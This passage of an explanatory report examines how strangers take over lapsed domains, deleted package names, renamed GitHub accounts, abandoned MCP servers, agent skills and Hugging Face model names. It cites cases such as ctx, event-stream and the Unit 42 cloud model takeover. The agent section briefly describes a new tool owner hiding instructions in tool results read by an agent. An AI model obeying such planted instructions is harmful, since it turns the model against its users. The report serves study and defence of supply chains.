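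Unlike in the usual design, the server in this experiment answered queries. It named watchTowr as the owner of every domain anyone asked about, and public lookup sites such as VirusTotal displayed the false answer. Giving false answers is harder to defend than returning an error, but it exposed a fault that silent logging would have missed. Some certificate authorities, the companies that issue websites' security certificates, took a domain owner's email address from WHOIS and sent their approval request there. When the researchers asked GlobalSign for a certificate for microsoft.mobi, it offered whois@watchtowr.com as an approval address, and the researchers stopped before obtaining the certificate. Google then petitioned the industry's rule-making forum to end the use of WHOIS for this purpose.

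The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit security group, now runs the old server and passes on the correct .mobi records. Outdated callers therefore keep working, which helps their users but gives nobody a reason to correct the address. In *Sources of Domain Contact Information?* (2024), a thread on a Mozilla mailing list, Hanno Böck pointed to a widely used WHOIS tool that also still listed a vanished server for two other domain endings. A domain-parking company owned that server's domain. ICANN (2025) later warned that such rogue servers could return false ownership details or exploit flaws in the software that called them.

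Criminals' tools also contain outdated addresses. A web shell is a page that an intruder leaves on a hacked server to control it later. Developers of some popular web shells hid a line of code that reported each new installation to a domain they owned. For *Backdooring Your Backdoors*, watchTowr registered more than 40 of these domains after they had lapsed, logged the requests and returned errors. It identified over 4,000 hacked systems, more than 3,900 of them through a single web shell.

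The web shell's page included an invisible image stored on the shell author's domain. When someone opened the page, their browser requested the image, which revealed the page's location. One web shell also put its own password in the request. Replying with an error message doesn't prevent this, because the caller sends the password before it receives any reply, so a researcher who only receives requests can still end up with passwords to some of the hacked machines.

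### How much of the traffic is left over

Every machine on the internet receives uninvited requests from search engines, scanners and password-guessing programs, so a large number of requests proves little by itself. This is less of a problem for the bucket requests, because most were for a particular old file that a scanner would be unlikely to guess. For domains, researchers need a control group.

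*Domains Do Change Their Spots*, by So, Miramirkhani and colleagues, describes an experiment in which the team registered 201 expired domains in 2019 for a total of $1,464.64 and gave each its own server. They also ran 52 identical "placebo" servers without domain names. Anything that called a placebo could only have found it by scanning, so the team treated the same caller as a bot wherever else it appeared. They removed more bots with the help of public blocklists, hidden links that only a bot would follow and several other tests.

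Over four months the domains received 650.7 million requests from 5.5 million addresses. Of these requests, 195 million went to SSH, a service for logging in to a machine remotely. Only 110,000 addresses sent them, the pattern that password guessing produces. The team's filters marked about a third of all the addresses as suspicious. The least popular domains received requests from about as many addresses as the placebos did, while the most popular received them from over ten times as many as the busiest placebos. The most popular domains included a former tracker for file-sharing software, a service that counted computer use in university labs, and a domain that a common Android library contacted.

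In a preliminary test, So and colleagues found that lookups of lapsed domains fell to roughly a tenth of their earlier level after re-registration. The remaining traffic didn't always fade over the following months, presumably because nothing caused the software sending it to stop.

Their first pilot gives the best idea of how common such domains are. From a sample of 20,000 domains that became available on one day, the team took the ten with the most past lookups, leaving out any that dropcatchers had already bought. Only two received clearly more traffic than the control machines. Most abandoned names therefore probably attract only scanners. Published experiments give the opposite impression because researchers pick promising names and then write about the best ones. The watchTowr team registered only buckets that looked interesting and says it left out much of what it saw, so its total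 of eight million requests to 150 buckets can't be used to estimate the traffic to a typical deleted bucket. An attacker can select in the same way, though, so the rarity of valuable names protects their former users less than it seems to.

Attackers do re-register old domains. *Domain-Z*, by Lever, Walls and colleagues, introduced the term "residual trust" for the reputation that passes to a domain's next owner. The study compared 179 million expired domains with public blacklists and with records of the domains that malware contacted between 2009 and 2015. It found 27,758 domains that had expired and changed hands before a blacklist listed them, or 8.7% of all the blacklisted domains. It also counted 238,279 domains that malware contacted only after they had expired, but the researchers acknowledge that this count is less reliable because malware also contacts harmless sites. Neither count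 shows that the new owners wanted the traffic intended for the previous owners. Some may have wanted only a name with a clean history.

*What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (2025) cites a report of criminals who registered the former domain of an analytics service that had closed in 2014. Online shops had never removed the service's code from their pages. In 2022 the criminals used the domain to supply more than 40 shops with code that stole credit card numbers.

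Buyers have many old domain names to choose from. In the first half of 2026, Infoblox counted over 50,000 dropcatch registrations a day under endings such as .com, nearly a fifth of all new registrations under those endings.

Numerical addresses also receive traffic meant for their previous owners. For *Measuring and Mitigating the Risk of IP Reuse on Public Clouds* (2022), Eric Pauley and colleagues rented more than three million short-lived servers from Amazon over 101 days, which gave them 1.5 million different addresses. They received over five million messages that cloud services were still sending to earlier tenants, some containing financial transactions or people's locations. *A Multi-Cloud View of Internet Background Radiation* (2026), a study of unsolicited internet traffic, reports that its rented servers still picked up "traffic spillover" from previous tenants.

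### Accounts that come with the domain

A domain's new holder can also request access to the old owner's accounts on services, without waiting for calls to arrive.

Holders of numerical internet addresses can lose control of them when an email domain lapses, much like the package maintainer in the earlier example. Lever and colleagues found hundreds of contact emails on expired domains in the records of the regional registries that allocate these addresses. A stranger could buy one of those domains, request a password reset and take control of a block of addresses. *The Abandoned Side of the Internet* (2014) found that 214 expired domains in the European registry's records gave control of 773 blocks of 256 addresses and 54 whole networks. About 90% of these resources were still in use, although anyone could have bought the domains.

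In January 2025 Dylan Ayrey of the security company Truffle Security reported a version that affects failed companies. Many start-ups have their staff sign in to outside services with a company Google account. Ayrey bought one failed start-up's domain, created new Google accounts under the former employees' addresses, and used them to sign in to services the company had used, including Slack, Zoom and ChatGPT. He couldn't read the old mailboxes, but the services let him in because they matched each email address to an existing account.

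The accounts the company left behind could still be used to act on other services in its name, and they all became available at once when it let the domain go. An organisation that wants to close safely would have to delete such accounts first, while it still controls the addresses that prove it owns them.

### Smart-home apps without a vendor

The experiments so far waited for callers at an abandoned name, but *When Apps Outlive Vendors* (Kang, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) started with the callers. It examined 61,500 Android apps that a classifier had labelled as companions to devices such as smart plugs and cameras. Google's store had dropped 54,886 of them, and the other 6,614 had gone at least two years without an update. The researchers turned each app back into readable code, extracted the web addresses written into it and checked whether those addresses still worked.

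Every app contained at least one unreachable domain name. Of the 168,718 different names, 24.2% were unreachable. The study didn't measure how many had expired, and a stranger can't register most kinds of unreachable name. The most common, ns.adobe.com, appeared in 28,657 apps, and the researchers rate it as no threat. In a comparison group of popular, maintained apps, 88.8% also contained an unreachable name.

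Changes of owner would be more worrying, but the evidence for them is limited. The team sampled 1,000 domains and found ownership histories for 737, most of which had the owner's details removed for privacy. Of the remaining 250 or so, 5.6% had changed owners. That is only about 14 domains, though 2,154 of the apps contained at least one of them.

The abandoned apps differed from maintained ones in where they could send data. Kang and colleagues report that 40.8% of the distinct destinations in abandoned apps were unreachable, blocklisted or under new ownership, compared with 0.4% in maintained apps. (Their separate counts for removed and outdated apps add up to 49%, but the gap is wide either way.) The data included device identifiers and precise locations. However, only 2.3% of the abandoned apps had such a flow, and the blocklists cover advertising networks as well as criminals. The figure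 likely to be quoted most, that 73.6% of the abandoned apps used software libraries with known security flaws, deserves little weight. Over half of the matches between a library and a flaw were wrong in a sample the researchers checked by hand, and the rate for maintained apps was almost as high, at 69.8%. Outdated encryption was twice as common in the maintained apps.

All of this evidence comes from reading code, which shows what an app could call but not what it does call on someone's phone. The Houseparty log complements it by recording real requests from an app whose service had closed. Together they suggest that when a vendor disappears, its apps keep running with the last addresses they received, and nobody is left to send a correction.

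### What carries over to agents

None of these experiments reported AI agents among the callers, so applying their findings to agents is an analogy. The analogy is close when an agent calls a tool at a saved web address, as in the earlier scenario of a vendor whose domain lapses. A new owner can get a valid certificate for the domain, as So and colleagues did for theirs, and the agent's software then has no sign that anything has changed. A scheduled agent would make the same call every week, much as an old Mac app keeps checking for updates.

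A request for a file in a bucket reveals an address and a file name, but an agent's request to a tool can contain whatever the task involves, such as a customer's name or the text of a contract. Researchers who repeated these experiments with abandoned agent tools would therefore collect private material even if their server never answered, as happened with the web shell's password.

The reply also matters more when the caller is an agent. An update checker expects a particular kind of file, and a signature can prove that the original publisher made it. A tool usually generates its answer when it is called, so the publisher can't sign it in advance. The agent's language model then reads that answer as text, and a hostile owner could hide instructions in a plausible result. The agent might ignore them, but the attacker wouldn't need to get a program past a signature check.

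Some differences favour agents. An old script that receives an error may retry every day for years. An agent can report that a tool has stopped working, which helps if somebody reads the report and the new owner hasn't replaced the tool with a working imitation. Houseparty's makers couldn't correct the copies on thousands of Macs, but a hosted service keeps its agents' configurations in one place, so its operator could search for every agent that still has a dead server's address and disconnect them all.

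## How do abandoned packages and lapsed maintainer accounts get taken over?

A stranger can gain the right to publish under a package's name without attacking the registry. They can buy the expired domain behind a maintainer's email address, register the name of a deleted package, claim an old account name on a code-hosting site, or offer to help a maintainer who has lost interest. Attackers have used all four methods. Researchers have counted expired domains, deleted names and old accounts, mostly in 2021, but scans cannot identify which maintainers have lost interest and are about to accept an offer of help.

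### Expired email domains

npm, the registry for JavaScript packages, publishes maintainers' email addresses along with their packages. An attacker can extract the domains from those addresses, look for any that are for sale, buy one, direct its mail to their own server and request a password reset. This fails if the account has two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, or if the maintainer logs in with a different address from the published one.

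In *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?*, Zahan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) collected the records of 1.63 million npm packages in June 2021 and found about 93,000 email domains in them. A bulk search at the registrar GoDaddy listed 5,346 of the domains as available, but 33 of the first 50 they checked by hand were not. They then checked the whole list by hand and found 2,818 available domains. Maintainers using those domains had 8,494 packages.

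Most of these packages mattered little, with an average of 2.4 other packages depending on each. But 33 were among the 14,892 most popular on npm, and those averaged 11.1 million downloads a year. The researchers then searched only popular packages that nobody had updated for two years and found 15 domains for sale. The accounts linked to those domains controlled 899 packages. The researchers didn't try any password resets, and some of the accounts may have had two-factor authentication.

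Gu, Ying and colleagues, in *Investigating Package Related Security Threats in Software Registries* (2023), monitored six registries for a year from January 2021. They put the price of a domain at $2 to $20 a year, so registering the 15 domains for a year would have cost at most $300. In five of the registries, they found 16,807 accounts open to takeover, with 40,327 packages. The total includes both accounts with expired email domains and accounts tied to deleted GitHub accounts, because some registries let maintainers sign in through GitHub. The share of accounts at risk ranged from 0.44% at Cargo, the registry for the Rust language, to 4.96% for Go language packages.

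The figure for PyPI, Python's registry, is rough. PyPI doesn't publish login addresses, so the team used the contact addresses in the packages. On npm, where the team could compare the two, the contact and login addresses matched for about two thirds of the accounts.

Both studies describe 2021, and the registries have changed since. According to Gu and colleagues, npm made a second login factor compulsory in March 2022, which blocks this route unless the second factor is a code sent by email. PyPI has begun checking for expired domains. Fewer accounts on these two registries are therefore probably exposed today.

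### Ten days with ctx

PyPI introduced its checks some time after an attack on ctx, a small Python package that had not changed since 2014. Python Security's *Account Takeover and Malicious Replacement of ctx Project* gives the timeline. On 10 May 2022, somebody tried to reset the password of the account that owned ctx. On 14 May at 18:40 UTC, somebody registered the expired domain used in the account's email address. Twelve minutes later they reset the password, and 26 minutes after that they published the first malicious version. The account had no two-factor authentication.

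The Hacker News (2022) reports that Lance Vick, a security consultant, had publicly described the same trick for npm on 10 May. The attacker may have got the idea from him, but the only evidence is the matching date.

The new ctx read the computer's environment variables, settings that often hold passwords and cloud keys, and sent them to a web address. Reports reached PyPI on 24 May, and its administrators removed the package that morning, just under ten days after the first malicious upload.

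PyPI estimates that it served 27,000 malicious copies of ctx, but the number of victims was probably much smaller. The package had about 1,600 downloads a day before the attack, and downloads at that rate would account for more than half of the total. Python Security attributes most of the additional downloads to mirrors, servers that copy the whole registry and fetch every new release. Only one other package on PyPI listed ctx as a dependency.

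Python Security recommends that projects protect themselves by both pinning, which means fixing the exact version they will install, and checking each file's hash, a fingerprint that changes if the file does. According to the list of uploads, the attacker deleted the original version, 0.1.2, on 21 May and four minutes later uploaded a file whose name marks it as another build of 0.1.2. A project that had pinned only the version number might have accepted that file, but a hash check would have rejected it.

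### Names of deleted packages

When a maintainer deletes a package from PyPI, anyone can register the name. Researchers at JFrog, a software security company, tested this by publishing an empty package as version 1.0.0, deleting it, and publishing another under the same name from a different account as version 4.0.0. Python's installer, pip, listed the second package as an ordinary update and installed it without a warning.

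Gu and colleagues counted the names that had become available this way and looked at what had happened to them. Their npm count starts in August 2021.

| | PyPI | npm |
|---|---|---|
| Names of removed packages | 110,096 | 62,395 |
| Open to anyone | 85,192 | 38,496 |
| Reused by the same maintainer | 16,621 | 1,883 |
| Reused by somebody else | 8,283 | 229 |
| Held by npm after it removed malware | not applicable | 21,787 |

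Two programmers can easily think of the same name, so the 8,283 PyPI names that went to somebody else should not all be counted as attacks. The count of 85,192 open names is also too high, because PyPI blocks the names of packages it removed as malicious and the researchers had no complete list of those. The researchers found that 561 packages on PyPI and 228 on npm still required a package that no longer existed. Anyone who registered one of the missing names could have supplied code to the packages that required it.

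JFrog's *Revival Hijack*, from 2024, gives a newer count of about 120,000 reusable names on PyPI. Excluding spam and malware, 22,000 of these packages had either more than 100,000 downloads or more than six months of activity. JFrog also reports that maintainers remove an average of 309 packages a month. At that rate it would take over 30 years to reach 120,000, so the 309 presumably covers a narrower group.

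JFrog then registered more than 60 of the most downloaded names and published empty packages under them. In three months, these drew almost 200,000 downloads. One package, jaydebeapi3, accounted for 178,359 of them, because a popular programming tool was still recommending it five years after its removal. The next nine had about 21,600 in total. JFrog believes that nearly all of the downloads would have led to somebody running the code, but some may have come from mirrors, which also fetch new packages, as they did with ctx. JFrog gave its packages a very low version number so that existing users would not receive them as updates, but a real attacker would choose a high one to reach those users too.

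JFrog also caught an attacker using this route. The developer of pingdomv3, a Python package for a website-monitoring service, had last updated it in April 2020. On 27 March 2024, he published a version telling users to stop using it, and three days later he deleted the project. Almost at once, a stranger registered the name and published the same code as version 1.0.0. On 12 April, the stranger added a hidden instruction to fetch and run further code on build servers. JFrog's scanner flagged it the same day, and PyPI removed it. The developer had tried to retire his package responsibly, but deleting it made the name available. If he had left the last version up with its warning, the stranger could not have registered the name.

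### Old account names on GitHub

Go packages have no central registry account, and a package's name is the address of its code, such as github.com/alice/tool. If Alice renames her GitHub account, GitHub redirects the old address to the new one. Programs that use her package keep working, so their developers have no reason to update the address. If a stranger then registers the name alice and creates a project called tool, GitHub stops redirecting, and the programs receive the stranger's code. Alice still controls her renamed account and may not notice.

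Gu and colleagues found 12,121 Go packages exposed in this way, about 2% of the Go packages on GitHub and 4% of those on GitLab. A few of the names may not have been available yet, because GitHub holds a deleted account's name for 90 days. Programmers were still using the old addresses. In a month of records from one download server, for example, all 6,066 downloads of one package came through its old address.

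GitHub tries to prevent this by blocking reuse of a project's old name if people had copied the project more than 100 times before the account changed its name (Paganini, 2023). Researchers have repeatedly found ways around the block. Checkmarx's *Attacking the Software Supply Chain with a Simple Rename* describes one that exposed more than 10,000 packages for Go and two other languages until GitHub fixed it. Security Affairs' *A new Repojacking attack exposed over 4,000 GitHub repositories to hack* reported a fourth way in 2023. The threshold also works poorly for Go because, as an article on Vulners explains, a public mirror stores copies of Go packages, so a package may have many users but few copies made directly from GitHub.

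At least one abandoned package, the PHP password library phpass, was probably taken over. SANS ISC's *ctx Python Library Updated with "Extra" Features* reports the same malicious web address in both ctx and phpass. CNCF TAG Security's *PyPI Library ctx and PHP’s PHPass compromised due to account takeover* attributes the two attacks to a lapsed email domain and a lapsed GitHub account. It also puts phpass's downloads at 2.5 million, presumably a lifetime total. According to Risky Biz News, the maintainers had abandoned phpass and deleted its releases the previous September, so most developers had already moved to other libraries.

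### How a volunteer got event-stream

In 2018, an attacker got control of event-stream, a popular JavaScript toolkit for handling data as it arrives, by asking its owner for it. Dominic Tarr had written the package, and 3,931 other packages used it. It was one of 422 packages he owned, and he had not made a regular release for two years. A GitHub user called right9ctrl offered to take over. "He wanted to maintain the module, so I gave it to him," Tarr explained afterwards, according to eWeek's *Node.js Event-Stream Hack Exposes Supply Chain Security Risks*.

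Snyk's *A post-mortem of the malicious event-stream backdoor* (2018) reconstructs what the volunteer did. After a few harmless changes, on 9 September they made event-stream depend on a small, then harmless package called flatmap-stream and released the result as version 3.3.6. A week later they removed the dependency and released version 4.0.0. Anyone who read the current code saw nothing unusual, but projects set to stay on version 3 kept installing 3.3.6. On 5 October, a new version of flatmap-stream appeared with malicious code, and new installations of event-stream 3.3.6 fetched it automatically.

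The malicious code was encrypted, and the key was the one-line description of Copay, a bitcoin wallet, so the code did nothing in any other program. Inside Copay, it looked for accounts with more than 100 bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash and sent their private keys to the attacker. Copay first said no public version contained the code but later confirmed that several did, according to npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018).

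Nobody suspected an attack until 20 November, 46 days after the harmful version appeared. npm removed it on 26 November, after about 8 million downloads. The discovery was partly luck, because the malicious code happened to use an outdated encryption function. This produced a warning in another popular tool, and one of that tool's developers asked why.

In his *statement on event-stream compromise* (2018), Tarr wrote that JavaScript developers had long shared publishing rights with people who offered help, and that he had done so before without trouble. He was getting nothing from the package but responsibility. Formal ways to transfer a package name exist, but *Dumb Ways for an Open Source Project to Die* says they routinely take longer than copying the code and starting again under a new name. A quick private handover is therefore tempting for everyone involved.

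There is no count of malicious handovers, and one would be hard to make because the registry's records look the same for honest and malicious maintainers. Zahan and colleagues found 645 popular npm packages whose maintainers had all been inactive for two years. That figure gives some idea of how many owners might welcome an offer to take over, but it doesn't measure how often such offers are malicious.

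### Automatic updates

Few of the developers who installed the malicious flatmap-stream had chosen it. Many projects accept any version of a package within a range, so they receive small updates automatically. An attacker who controls a package can therefore reach its existing users without persuading any of them. In watchTowr's experiment with abandoned storage folders, by contrast, a stranger had to wait for old software to request a particular file.

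Pinning every version would stop this, but projects would then have to install security patches by hand, and many don't. Miller, Jahanshahi and colleagues found in *Understanding the Response to Open-Source Dependency Abandonment in the npm Ecosystem* (2025) that version ranges would have delivered 70% of the security patches in their sample automatically.

Waiting before accepting a new version offers only partial protection. JFrog's *N-Day Hijack* found that a 14-day delay would have avoided every hijack in its case study. The same delay would have protected users of ctx, but event-stream's attacker went unnoticed for more than six weeks. A delay also works only if someone else finds the problem first, by installing the new version or scanning it.

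An agent that reinstalls its packages each time it starts would likewise receive a hijacked version on its next scheduled run, perhaps with nobody watching. When a server that provides tools changes owners, every customer gets the new owner's tools at once, usually with no file to pin or hash. Both points are inferences from how packages work, since none of these studies measured agents.

### What users do about an abandoned package

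Miller and colleagues also studied package abandonment, using 28,100 npm packages that had at least 10,000 downloads in some month between 2015 and 2020. They counted a package as abandoned if its maintainer had announced that maintenance had ended, for example by making the GitHub project read-only or writing "no longer maintained" at the top of its description. Without an announcement, they counted a package as abandoned only if it had two years of regular activity followed by two years with none. By this strict definition, 4,108 of the packages, or 15%, were abandoned during the six years.

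The team then took a random sample of GitHub projects and found 2,288 that were directly using one of these packages when it was abandoned and were still active afterwards. By September 2023, 419 of them (18%) had removed the package, after 13.5 months on average. That average leaves out the 82% that hadn't removed it, so a typical project takes far longer than 13.5 months, if it removes the package at all.

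Among projects that didn't receive updates automatically, 17% installed an ordinary update and 44% installed a security patch. When a package was abandoned, projects that kept their other packages current were more likely to remove it. Projects that used automatic dependency-management tools were not clearly more likely to do so, perhaps because these tools announce new versions and an abandoned package has none.

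Keeping an abandoned package can be reasonable. For the 22 maintainers questioned in *Designing Abandabot*, whether abandonment mattered depended on how deeply the package was built into their project, how important its function was, whether alternatives existed, and outside pressures. A ten-line package that formats dates may work for years without attention. The takeover risk remains even if the current version works, because it depends on who can publish the next one.

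### Does a notice of abandonment help?

Projects removed abandoned packages faster when the maintainer had announced the abandonment. At any given time, a project that still used such a package was 1.58 times as likely to remove it as one that still used a silently abandoned package (95% confidence interval 1.26 to 1.98). Miller and colleagues conclude that maintainers should leave a notice as their last act.

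The study can't show that the notices caused the difference, although a notice would plausibly help. The researchers adjusted for the age, size, activity and management of the projects that used the packages, but not for differences between the packages. A maintainer who writes a notice may also recommend a replacement, or may be stopping because JavaScript now has the same function built in. Either would make the package easier to remove, even if the notice had no effect.

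The study also measures the time to removal from different starting points. For a silent package, it counts from the last change to the code, which nobody could have known at the time was the last. For an announced package, it counts from the notice, which may come after months of neglect. Suppose work on two packages stops on 1 January, and a user of each removes it a year later. If one maintainer posts a notice on 1 October, the study records three months for that package and twelve for the other, although both users acted on the same day.

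Miller and colleagues repeated the analysis without packages that later became active again and got consistent results, but that doesn't solve either problem. A better test would post notices on a random half of a group of silent packages and compare removals between the two halves from the same date. Until somebody does that, 1.58 is best read as an association that probably overstates the effect. A notice is still worth posting because it takes a few minutes and does little harm, as long as the maintainer doesn't then delete the package and release its name.

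### Why silence is a poor signal

Estimates of how many packages are abandoned depend mostly on how long a package must go without updates before researchers count it. *Security Issues in Language-based Software Ecosystems* (2019) counted 496,000 of about 801,000 npm packages, or 62%, as abandoned because they had no release in a year. It warns that this is too high because some packages are so simple that they are finished. Zahan and colleagues required two years without a change and still found 59%. Miller and colleagues, who also required a period of regular work beforehand, found 15% among widely used packages. *Understanding Abandonment and Slowdown Dynamics in the Maven Ecosystem* (2025) found that about one in four Java packages did not last beyond the year it was created.

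Unanswered bug reports are not a clear sign that a package is abandoned. *What About Our Bug?* examined 30,340 bug reports for 500 of the most depended-upon npm packages. Half of the projects responded to at least 70% of their reports, and reports often went unanswered for reasons other than neglect, such as a fault in another package. A project can also be neglected while it looks active. *Dumb Ways for an Open Source Project to Die* describes exhausted maintainers who still merge spelling corrections but have not made a real decision in years.

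In the takeovers described here, the warning sign was renewed activity. The package ctx had gone over seven years without a release, pingdomv3 almost four and event-stream about two before new versions appeared. A program that rates packages by their latest release would have raised its ratings of all three just as they became dangerous. A new release after a long gap deserves closer scrutiny than the gap itself, especially if it comes from a new maintainer or an account whose email domain was recently registered.

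When a tool that an agent relies on hasn't changed for a year, the agent's owner can't tell from the last release date whether the tool is finished or its maintainer has left. Asking the maintainer would be more informative, as long as the owner also checks that whoever replies is the person who used to run the tool.

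## Are the tools, skills and models that agents use already being orphaned?

Yes, public lists of MCP servers and agent skills already contain more than 20,000 entries whose files have moved or disappeared, and a stranger could probably claim a few hundred of the names that such lists depend on. Cloud platforms have also offered AI models whose publishers had deleted their accounts. Researchers took over two of those model names to show that it was possible, but nobody appears to have confirmed a criminal takeover of an abandoned agent tool.

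### Dead links and redirects in MCP registries

Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, collected 67,057 entries for MCP servers from six public registries in late June and early July 2025. Some entries lead to the same code, so there are fewer distinct servers than entries. Two of the registries, Smithery and npm, store the servers' files. The other four (mcp.so, MCP Market, MCP Store and Pulse MCP) mostly list links, and over 99% of their 52,539 entries lead to GitHub.

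Li and Gao requested every link in those four registries, and 1,379 of them (2.6%) returned a "not found" error. The rate ranged from 0.14% at Pulse MCP to almost 7% at mcp.so. They take the error to mean that the owner deleted the server, but GitHub returns the same error for private code, so some owners may only have made their code private.

A stranger can revive a dead link only if the owner has deleted the whole account, which frees its name. The stranger's project then appears under the old entry in the registry. Li and Gao therefore checked whether each account still existed on GitHub, and found that 212 of the 1,379 dead links pointed to accounts that no longer existed.

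Another 304 links still worked only because GitHub redirected them from an old account name to a new one, and the old name seemed to be free. As with Go packages, a stranger who takes the old name can break the redirect. For 139 of these links, the registry also had a newer entry for the same server under the new account name, so a user could easily pick the wrong entry. Redirected links are probably more dangerous than dead ones, because a dead link's error prompts people to look elsewhere.

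The 516 links are about 1% of the total. A hijacker would mostly reach people installing a server for the first time, who follow the registry's link to find the code and setup instructions. Many existing users run their server with npx, a command that can fetch the latest version from npm at every start, so they are exposed to a hijack of the maintainer's npm account instead. Li and Gao didn't count how many of those accounts had lapsed email domains.

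Some servers also depend on domains that can expire. The security company OX found expired domains among 15,465 indexed MCP servers, according to The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026).

### Calls to tools that users had removed

Li and Gao also tested what happens on the user's side after a server is gone, using Claude Desktop and three coding applications (Cursor, Windsurf and Cline). They ran each test five times with each of three language models, except on Claude Desktop, which supported only one of the three.

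Each time it calls the model, the application sends a list of the current tools and the conversation history. When a user removes a server, its tools disappear from the list but stay in the history. If no listed tool suits the task, the model may request an old one from the history. None of the four applications checked whether the tool still existed before trying to call it. Windsurf made the fewest such calls and Cline the most.

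The calls failed, so this is a fault rather than a takeover. A failed call could still lead the model to choose a wrong tool instead. Removing a tool from the configuration doesn't remove every inbound reference to it, because saved conversations still contain its name. The models tested, such as GPT-4o, are now well out of date, and newer ones may make the mistake less often, but the missing check was in the applications.

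A model's training data can contain outdated references too. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* that coding agents install deprecated servers they know from training, including some with serious flaws that nobody is fixing. This can cause harm even if no stranger takes over an abandoned server. The maintainer of a retired server can put a warning on its page but can't delete its name from a model that has already learned it, so the server may keep gaining users after it is retired.

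### Skills in claimable repositories

For *Context Matters* (2026), Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues had collected 238,180 unique agent skills by March 2026 from GitHub and three marketplaces: ClawHub, Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory.

ClawHub stores the skills it lists, and the team could download all 16,755 of them. The other two marketplaces depend on repositories, or project folders, that belong to the skills' authors on GitHub. In those repositories, 21,800 of the listed skills were missing. That is nearly a fifth of the two marketplaces' 112,631 entries. (The missing skills are not part of the 238,180, which includes only skills the team could download.)

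Most of the 21,800 links are probably of no use to an attacker. Holzbauer and colleagues attribute them to changes in repository structure, so an author may only have renamed a folder. A stranger can't add files to somebody else's repository, so an attacker can claim these links only if the account name or the repository is free.

To find claimable repositories, the team registered the old account names on GitHub and entered the old repository names in the form for creating a repository. The form showed whether GitHub would accept each name. The team did not submit it, so no repositories were created and existing redirects continued to work. They kept the account names so that nobody else could register them.

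Seven repositories were open to hijacking, and 121 skills depended on them. Skills.sh listed 77 of these skills in five of the repositories, and SkillsDirectory listed the other 44 in the remaining two. According to the download counts on Skills.sh, the median hijackable skill had 25 downloads and the most popular had 2,032. An attacker would have reached very few users through most of these skills, but many more through one or two.

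Skills.sh fetches a skill from GitHub whenever someone installs it, so new users would receive the hijacker's version. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) notes that existing users could also receive it as a routine update. But many skills spread by copying. *Skill Constellations* (2026) traced 2.19 million cases in which a GitHub repository adopted a skill, and describes the result as a supply chain without a registry, versions or provenance. A hijacker who takes over the original repository can't change copies already in other people's repositories, and the original author can't repair them either.

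### Why one study found hundreds and the other found seven

The two results are easy to misread as conflicting estimates of the same thing.

| | MCP servers | Agent skills |
|---|---|---|
| Date | June and July 2025 | March 2026 |
| Where the researchers looked | 52,539 links in four registries | About 10,000 repositories behind two marketplaces |
| What they checked | Whether the account still existed | Whether GitHub would let a new holder recreate the repository |
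| Which names they checked | All dead or redirected links | Only repositories with five or more stars |
| Result | 516 links | 7 repositories, with 121 skills |

Li and Gao found 516 links whose account name looked free. Some of those names were probably unavailable, because the lookup can't detect GitHub's 90-day hold on deleted names or its block on recreating popular repositories. So 516 is closer to a maximum for the links in the sample.

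Anyone could have registered the GitHub account names behind the seven repositories in the skill study on the day the team checked. Seven is a minimum, because the team had to register each test account by hand and so left out repositories with fewer than five stars, GitHub's version of likes. This cutoff excluded a great many repositories. Among those with skills that security scanners had flagged, which were otherwise much like a random sample, 43% had no stars.

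Leaving those out may matter, because stars seem to be a poor guide to how widely a skill is used. *Skill Constellations* found that a few repositories were the source of almost all copies, and that stars didn't identify them. Reviewing the 100 most-starred repositories would have prevented 0.5% of later adoptions of high-risk skills, compared with 14.9% for the 100 that ranked highest in the study's network of copies. Some claimable repositories may therefore have many more users than their low star counts suggest.

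The skill study also seems to have covered only redirects, since the team had to download a skill to analyse it and a deleted repository has nothing to download. It is therefore fairer to compare its seven repositories with Li and Gao's 304 redirected links. Those links were 0.58% of all links, while the seven repositories were about 0.07% of those behind the two marketplaces. GitHub's refusals and the five-star limit partly explain the remaining gap, which is about eightfold. Age may also matter, because most skills were only months old and few of their authors had had time to rename an account.

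Nobody can tell how large each part is, because Holzbauer and colleagues report how many repositories passed their test but not how many they tried. The eightfold gap is therefore not an error rate for Li and Gao's method. Entering the names from Li and Gao's list in GitHub's form would give that error rate, but it would require registering several hundred accounts by hand.

### Model names on Hugging Face

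Developers publish AI models on the site Hugging Face under an account name and a model name, such as alice/translator, and other people's programs use that full name to download the model. When an account is deleted, Hugging Face makes the account name available again. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), written for Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examines the consequences.

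If Alice deletes her Hugging Face account, downloads of alice/translator fail until somebody claims the name. If she first transfers the model to another account, Hugging Face redirects requests to the new location, as GitHub does, and downloads keep working after she deletes the old account. If a stranger then registers the old account name and uploads a different model called translator, her users start downloading that model without noticing.

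Large cloud platforms also let customers run models from Hugging Face, and the researchers searched the platforms' catalogues for models whose authors had gone.

| Where | What the researchers found | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Google Vertex AI | Several models still marked as verified after their authors had deleted their accounts | Google scans for orphaned models every day and blocks their deployment |
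| Microsoft Azure AI Foundry | Several such models still available to customers | No change reported |
| Kaggle, Google's data science site | Several vulnerable models in the catalogue | No change reported |
| Open-source projects on GitHub | Thousands of projects that referred to claimable names | No change reported |

The researchers carried out a takeover on both Vertex AI and Azure. They registered a deleted author's name, uploaded a model under the old model's name, and deployed it through the platform. The model contained code that connected back to their server and let them run commands on the machine. On Vertex AI, they reached a container with limited access to anything else. On Azure, they obtained the permissions of the service running the model, which they describe as a first foothold in the customer's cloud environment.

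These demonstrations are stronger evidence than an available account name or an accepted form, because every step of the attack worked on a real platform. But they involved only one model on each platform, and the researchers say only that "several" others were claimable. The method was also riskier than the one in the skill study, because any customer who deployed the same model before the researchers removed their code would have run that code too.

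Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem to Google in February 2025 and discussed it with Microsoft and Hugging Face. The only change they describe is Google's daily scan, which protects Vertex AI customers but not people who download models directly. When they published in September 2025, they wrote that the risk still existed. *Your Space is My Zone* (Gu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) also found that Hugging Face let people reuse the names of deleted accounts.

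### Addresses of hosted apps

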